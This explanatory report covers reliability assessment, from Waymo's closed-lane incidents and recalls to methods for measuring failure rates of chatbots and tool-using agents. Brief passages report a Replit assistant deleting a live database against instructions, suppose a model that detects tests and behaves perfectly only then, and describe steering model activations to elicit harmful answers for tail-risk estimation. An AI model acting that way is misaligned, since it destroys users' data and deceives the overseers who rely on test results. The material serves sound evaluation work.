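Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered the same closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo issued a further update on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but on 9 November three more drove into lanes that workers had coned off.

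California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now its remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Rivers reports that this recall had no fix at the end of the month.

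Potter reports that Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company described the recalls as standard steps in improving its technology and again pointed to its overall crash record.

That record and the department's finding can both be right. The crash comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes, so it misses a car that speeds past road workers without hitting anyone. Rivers cites the company as saying that none of the 11 autumn incidents ended in a collision. But from 11 incidents without a collision, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 24% of such incidents would end in one. Even that bound assumes the incidents were independent, which they were not, because several cars made the same mistake at the same closure.

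Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year, so the evidence does not rule out about 24 collisions a year with workers, trucks or barriers. If each injured somebody, Waymo's injury rate over its 200 million miles a year would rise from 0.67 to 0.79 per million miles. That is still 79% below the human benchmark, but road crews would bear nearly all the added risk. The assessor of the reactor software set a separate, stricter limit for pipe breaks for the same reason.

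Other recalls also concern situations that make up a tiny share of driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed an incident in which an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. As developers remove the common causes of crashes, such situations are likely to account for more of the remaining risk.

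A rate per mile is a poor way to measure these incidents. For closed lanes, the useful figure is the share of closures that the cars fail to respect, but the published incidents give only the number of failures, not the number of closures the cars encountered. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. If "reliably" meant fewer than one incursion in 1,000 closures, showing this with 95% confidence would take 2,995 varied closures without an incursion. Waymo could collect these using the specialists who still test its cars on freeways, but the cautious rule would restart the count after every relevant software update.

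## Language models and agents

When a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice, the company that runs it gets no equivalent of a crash report, and the customer may never find out. The same model can also serve one group of users well and another badly. In November 2026 Zhao argued that a reliability claim for a language model must specify the users, the conditions of use and the exact service.

### A claim for a billing chatbot

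Zhao's example is a chatbot that handles billing disputes. It reads a limited account summary and the company's policy documents, answers questions and can pass the customer to a person, but it can't change an account. The company will accept it only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of conversations with a serious failure is below 2.5%. The company has to settle everything in the table before testing.

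| Part of the claim | Billing chatbot | Risk if the company leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers with disputed bills, in their real mix of languages and problems | Easy questions in one language make the service look better than it is |
| Task boundaries | One dispute, from the first message until an answer, a handover, the customer giving up or a limit on turns | Leaving out abandoned conversations hides failures |
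| Severity | Level 3 or above: materially wrong advice, a leak of account data or a false report that the dispute is settled | A clumsy phrase counts as much as a wrong refund |
| Judge | A written scoring guide and a model judge that experts have checked | A new judge changes the measured rate although the service is the same |
| Prompt | The standing instructions and the settings that control random word choice | A small edit changes the answers |
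| Retrieval | The policy documents and the way the service searches them | An outdated document produces wrong advice |
| Version | Model weights, filters and the routing of requests | The results describe a service that no longer exists |

Wrong advice of this kind has already reached the courts. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares.

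The scoring guide must also state whether handing a customer over to a person counts as a success. If it always does, a chatbot that hands over every customer never fails, so the company needs a separate limit on needless handovers.

Suppose the test finds 12 serious failures in 667 independent conversations, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The company can't accept the chatbot because the bound is above 2.5%, although the result doesn't prove that the true rate is. At the same rate of failure, the company would need about 1,440 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%. A test of 119 conversations with no serious failures would also be enough, but a chatbot that fails 1.8% of the time has only about a 12% chance of producing that result. Conversations about the same billing error may fail together, which reduces the effective sample size and means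 that more conversations are needed in each case.

The limit itself is lenient. At 10,000 conversations a day, a rate of 2.5% means 250 serious failures daily.

Customers also word the same question differently, and a model may answer one wording correctly and another wrongly. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the prompt format without changing the meaning shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If a chatbot never fails on the usual wording of a question but fails 20% of the time on a wording that one customer in ten uses, its failure rate on that question is 2%, but a tester who tries only the usual wording will measure zero. A random sample of real conversations already contains the different wordings in the right proportions, so adding a separate allowance for wording would count this risk twice.

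### Combining different kinds of task

A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task with different success rates. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (first released in November 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a Bayesian method for combining test results across tasks. It defines reliability as the probability that the model completes the next n tasks, drawn independently from the operational profile, without a failure. If the success rate p is known, this probability is pⁿ. If 1.8% of a chatbot's conversations contain a serious failure, its chance of handling 100 conversations without one is 0.982¹⁰⁰ ≈ 16%. When p is uncertain, the method averages pⁿ over the posterior distribution of p.

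The method sorts tasks into groups, such as coding and reading, and each group into kinds of task. If θ is the success rate on one kind of task, then

group success rate = Σ Ω θ, and overall success rate = Σ W × (group success rate),

where Ω is each kind's share of its group's use and W is each group's share of all use.

Results on one kind of task also inform the estimate for others in the same group. The method assumes that their success rates come from one Beta distribution with average μ and strength ν, where ν works like a number of imaginary earlier tests. If μ and ν were known, C successes in N tests would give an average of

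(C + μν) ÷ (N + ν).

If a model gets 6 out of 10 right on a new kind of reading task, in a group with an average μ of 0.85, its estimated accuracy on that task is 0.79 when ν is 30 and 0.83 when ν is 100. With 600 right out of 1,000, the estimates are 0.61 and 0.62, because the task's own results outweigh the group average. The full method also treats μ and ν as unknown and updates them using the group's results. Results in one group do not affect estimates for another.

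HIP-LLM gives μ a Beta prior with parameters a and b, and ν a Gamma prior with parameters c and d. Because an assessor may not know what to believe about μ and ν beforehand, the method accepts a range for each parameter. It repeats the calculation for many combinations and reports the highest and lowest results. The assessor needs to choose the ranges carefully, because some combinations may not match the belief they are meant to express. In the paper's example, an assessor believes that μ is probably between 0.8 and 0.9, and expresses this with a from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. But the prior average is a ÷ (a + b), so a = 8 with b = 4 gives only 0.67. The method is also less cautious than conservative Bayesian inference, because it considers only priors with these smooth shapes.

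### The same model under three task mixes

The HIP-LLM paper tests its method on four models, since replaced by newer ones, using two coding tests and two reading tests. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which uses multiple-choice questions from school exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The table applies three of the paper's task mixes to those scores, treating them as exact.

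| Share of RACE-H tasks | GPT-4o, one task | GPT-4o, ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5, one task | Sonnet 4.5, ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 4% | 87% | 25% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

GPT-4o's failure rate rises from 13% on the first mix to 41% on the last, while Sonnet's rises only from 11% to 15%. A company that doesn't know its own task mix could still make a useful claim about Sonnet's reliability on these tasks, but hardly any about GPT-4o's. The middle mix reflects the sizes of the two datasets. The developers chose it because they had no real usage data, and they don't present it as anyone's operational profile.

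Some of the published results contradict each other. Using the paper's weights for all four tests, GPT-4o's overall success rate is about 68%, the lowest of the four models. But the paper's forecast curves give every model an 80% to 87% chance of succeeding at the next task and rank GPT-4o second.

In a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6%, the HIP-LLM estimates from small samples were between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points too low when the task mix was right. A much simpler model, which treated each kind of task separately and used a flat prior, was 0.8 points too low. With larger samples, some of the reported HIP-LLM medians lie outside their 90% intervals, which cannot be correct. The usage weights are the useful part of the method, and an assessor can apply them without the rest.

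### Conversations with memory

HIP-LLM excludes conversations that carry over from one task to the next, because its formula pⁿ is valid only for independent tasks. The developers started every test with an empty history. In ordinary use, a chatbot that misreads an account in its second answer may build on the mistake in its third.

They also ran 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session, and the stored history grew to about 201 kilobytes. To represent the effect of memory, they raised the assumed BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%, and the overall estimate rose smoothly. This shows how the estimate changes with the success rate, but the calculation still treats the tasks as independent, so it doesn't test what happens when failures cluster.

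A hidden Markov model can represent clustered failures. It assumes that the conversation is in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own failure rate, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. *Modeling memory-dependent reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir, Popov and Zhao, 2026) proposed such a model for language models, and Zhao lists it among the candidate methods for conversations with memory.

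An invented example shows why the states matter. Suppose a conversation starts on track, where 1% of answers fail. After each answer, it has a 2% chance of becoming confused, a state in which 30% of answers fail. A confused conversation has a 10% chance of getting back on track after each answer. Over 20 answers, about 4% fail on average. An assessor who assumed that failures were independent would expect 44% of conversations to have none, but 62% have none because the failures are concentrated in fewer conversations. After a bad answer, the chance that the next one is also bad is about one in five.

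For the billing claim, the simplest remedy is to count each whole conversation as one demand and clear the chatbot's memory afterwards. If the chatbot retains information about customers between disputes, the assessor needs a model of this kind, or tests that cover a customer's whole history.

### Harmful answers too rare to sample

Ordinary sampling is enough for a limit of 2.5%. If the company also wanted account data to leak in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, it would need almost 300,000 test conversations without a leak to show this. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such small probabilities with fewer tests.

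A model generates its words partly at random, so a question it nearly always refuses may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it gave only its most likely answer, and to 74% at least once when 10,000 answers to each question were randomly sampled.

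To avoid sampling so many answers, they use importance sampling, as the reactor's testers did for start-up demands, but apply it to the answers.

1. Make an unsafe version of the model. Find the average difference between its internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add a multiple of that difference while the model writes.

2. Keep this version close to the original by blending the two sets of word probabilities and by returning to the original model partway through each answer. Use a tenth of the questions to choose the settings.

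3. Draw k answers from the unsafe version and let a judge mark the harmful ones.

4. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, then add up the weights and divide by k.

Suppose 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and each of those 100 is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 100 ÷ 500 ÷ 2,000 = 10⁻⁴. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

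Angell and colleagues' estimates closely matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per question while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That check is weak for the rarest answers. When harmful answers have a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 samples contain none 37% of the time, and the comparison left out questions for which ordinary sampling found none. The method also assumes that the unsafe version produces every important kind of harmful answer often enough. If it rarely produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester will have no warning. The method needs access to the model's weights, so customers of a hosted model can't use it.

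Rewording a question has large effects here too. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

### Forecasting the worst question

A company that expects its language model to receive 100,000 questions needs to know how badly the model will behave on the worst of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a few hundred questions.

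1. For each test question, estimate the probability p of the unwanted output.

2. Convert p into the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.

3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.

4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one question in 100,000.

Suppose the fitted line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the worst question in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in questions then shrinks the exponent by a third, so the forecast is about 0.002 for the worst in 10,000 and 0.017 for the worst in 100,000.

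Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with generated requests for instructions on 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were much further off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average, and was too low 72% of the time.

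Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass to calculate. A smaller test sampled whole answers and looked for a key word, and its forecasts were more accurate. The method assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, which would not hold for attackers who learn from failed attempts. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve.

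Angell and colleagues tried a similar forecast with their own estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst risk among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But all 7,725 came from 309 original questions, so a random split probably puts rewordings of most originals in both parts, which makes the test easier than real use.

### Scoring estimates of rare events

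To compare such methods, researchers need a score for wrong estimates, and common scores become infinite when a method returns zero. In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed one that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

with t running from q to p. The small number ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They multiply the loss by q^(α−2) so that the same relative error costs about the same at every rarity. With ε close to zero, the costs of a tenfold error are:

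| Setting | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| α = 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |

Parulekar and Liu estimated how often random text makes a given token (a word or part of a word) a language model's top choice for what comes next. They used small models of one, two and four layers, and took the true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, from about four billion random inputs. Which method performed best depended on α. An older method, QLD, splits each recorded internal activation into two parts and recombines parts from different activations as if they were independent. It tends to overestimate these probabilities.

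Their own method, GA-AMLS, approaches the rare event in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, copies and slightly changes them, then raises the threshold and repeats. Nine stages that each keep a tenth of the activations would give a probability of 10⁻⁹. The method assumes that a fitted curve describes how the activations vary. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. GA-AMLS matched or beat QLD when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but QLD did better when underestimates were penalized more. An assessor who wants to avoid false reassurance should therefore choose α before looking at the results.

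### Chosen outputs and whole services

The table shows what each of these methods estimates.

| Work | Quantity estimated | Source of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a harmful answer to one fixed question | The model's random choice of words |
| Jones and colleagues | Highest chance of a chosen output among many questions | Which questions arrive |
| Parulekar and Liu | Chance that one chosen token comes next | Random input text |

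None of these is the failure probability of a service. To calculate that probability for one kind of harm, the company would have to weight each question's risk by the operational profile and account for the retrieved documents, the filters and the earlier turns of the conversation. For leaks of account data, the model's risk on a fixed question may matter less than whether the search ever fetches another customer's record. If the service is restricted to one customer's data, the company can check that restriction with the methods for conventional software.

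### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or issuing refunds, and it may take many steps before anybody checks the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

To have a 99% chance of completing 100 independent steps without a mistake, an agent has to get each step right 99.99% of the time. Real steps are rarely independent. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, but an agent can also notice a mistake and correct it. If steps are independent and each succeeds 99% of the time, correcting nine out of ten mistakes raises the chance of finishing all 100 without an uncorrected mistake from about 37% to about 90%.

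Evaluators often describe an agent by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. An agent with a ten-hour horizon therefore fails half of its ten-hour tasks. If its chance of failure were constant for every minute of task length, it would complete 90% of 91-minute tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes or less. That conversion needs to be tested at the required success rate before anyone relies on it. Even then, the horizon would apply only to the evaluator's tasks and would not measure how much damage the failures do.

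In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures other than the success rate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The team used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, and again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.

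| Property | Measures | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, same mix of actions, same order of actions and similar cost on every run | Results varied a lot. Agents chose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Share of accuracy that survives tool faults, new data formats and rewording | Most models coped with faults and formats, but rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both | The match improved. The separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
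| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule, and how serious the violations are | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task.

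Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's results on one task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, so it isn't the probability of any event. They keep safety out of that average because averaging would hide a few disastrous actions. They also acknowledge that they used one software framework per benchmark and let a language model judge the violations.

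For an acceptance decision, the repeated runs are more useful than the overall score. An agent that succeeds on 70% of runs at a task will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time, but will succeed on all five only 17% of the time. The first figure suits a programmer who can pick out the good attempt, and the second is closer to what matters when an agent handles refunds that nobody reviews. Rabanser and colleagues also want stricter requirements for agents that act alone. They mention a Replit assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

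For an agent, Zhao's reliability claim covers a whole mission with defined permissions, tools, starting conditions and end. It counts harmful side effects as failures even when the final answer is right. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, like the paired models discussed earlier.

### Model judges and recognisable tests

People can't read every test conversation, so developers often let another language model judge them. Zhao notes that such judges may favour an answer because of its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing. If the judge catches a share s of serious failures and wrongly flags a share f of good conversations, the recorded failure rate is

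s × p + f × (1 − p),

where p is the true rate. Suppose the judge records 1.8% for the billing chatbot. If s is 80% and f is 0.5%, the true rate is 1.6%. If s is 60% and f is zero, it is 3.0%, and the chatbot misses its limit.

Experts can estimate s by giving the judge conversations that they know contain serious failures, but such examples are scarce. If the judge catches 14 out of 18, the 95% confidence interval for s is 52% to 94%. If the judge raises no false alarms, a recorded failure rate of 1.8% would then mean a true rate between 1.9% and 3.4%. Sampling error in the 1.8% would widen that range further.

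Tests also fail to represent real use if the model behaves differently in them. If a model recognised 90% of the test conversations as tests and behaved perfectly in those, a true failure rate of 2.5% would be measured as 0.25%. More tests of the same kind would only raise the assessor's confidence in the wrong number. Agents can also look up the answers to public benchmarks online, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, but real customers' problems have no published answers. The company can reduce both risks by testing on fresh, realistic conversations and comparing the results with an expert review of real ones. A large gap would show that the test is unrepresentative, whatever the cause.

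### When the provider changes the model

Many companies rent their model from a provider that can change the weights, filters or routing without notice. Zhao cites work by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A change in the middle of a test can go undetected. If a version that fails 1% of the time handled half the billing conversations and a newer one that fails 2.6% of the time handled the rest, the combined failure rate would be 1.8%, even though the version now in service is over the limit.

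A contract for a fixed version prevents some of this, as long as it also covers the filters and routing. The company should also monitor the service. Suppose experts review 500 random conversations a week, and the company investigates whenever they find 15 or more serious failures. At the usual failure rate of 1.8%, the experts would find nine on average, and chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. If the rate doubled, the company would have about an 80% chance of noticing in the first week. If it rose only to 2.6%, the chance would be about 30% in any one week.

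Some agents also change themselves by storing lessons from past tasks or adjusting their own weights. Pan and colleagues would treat every update the agent keeps as a repair with its own version number, and requalify the system after it. If the agent updated itself daily, the billing company would have one day to collect its 1,440 conversations before the next update.
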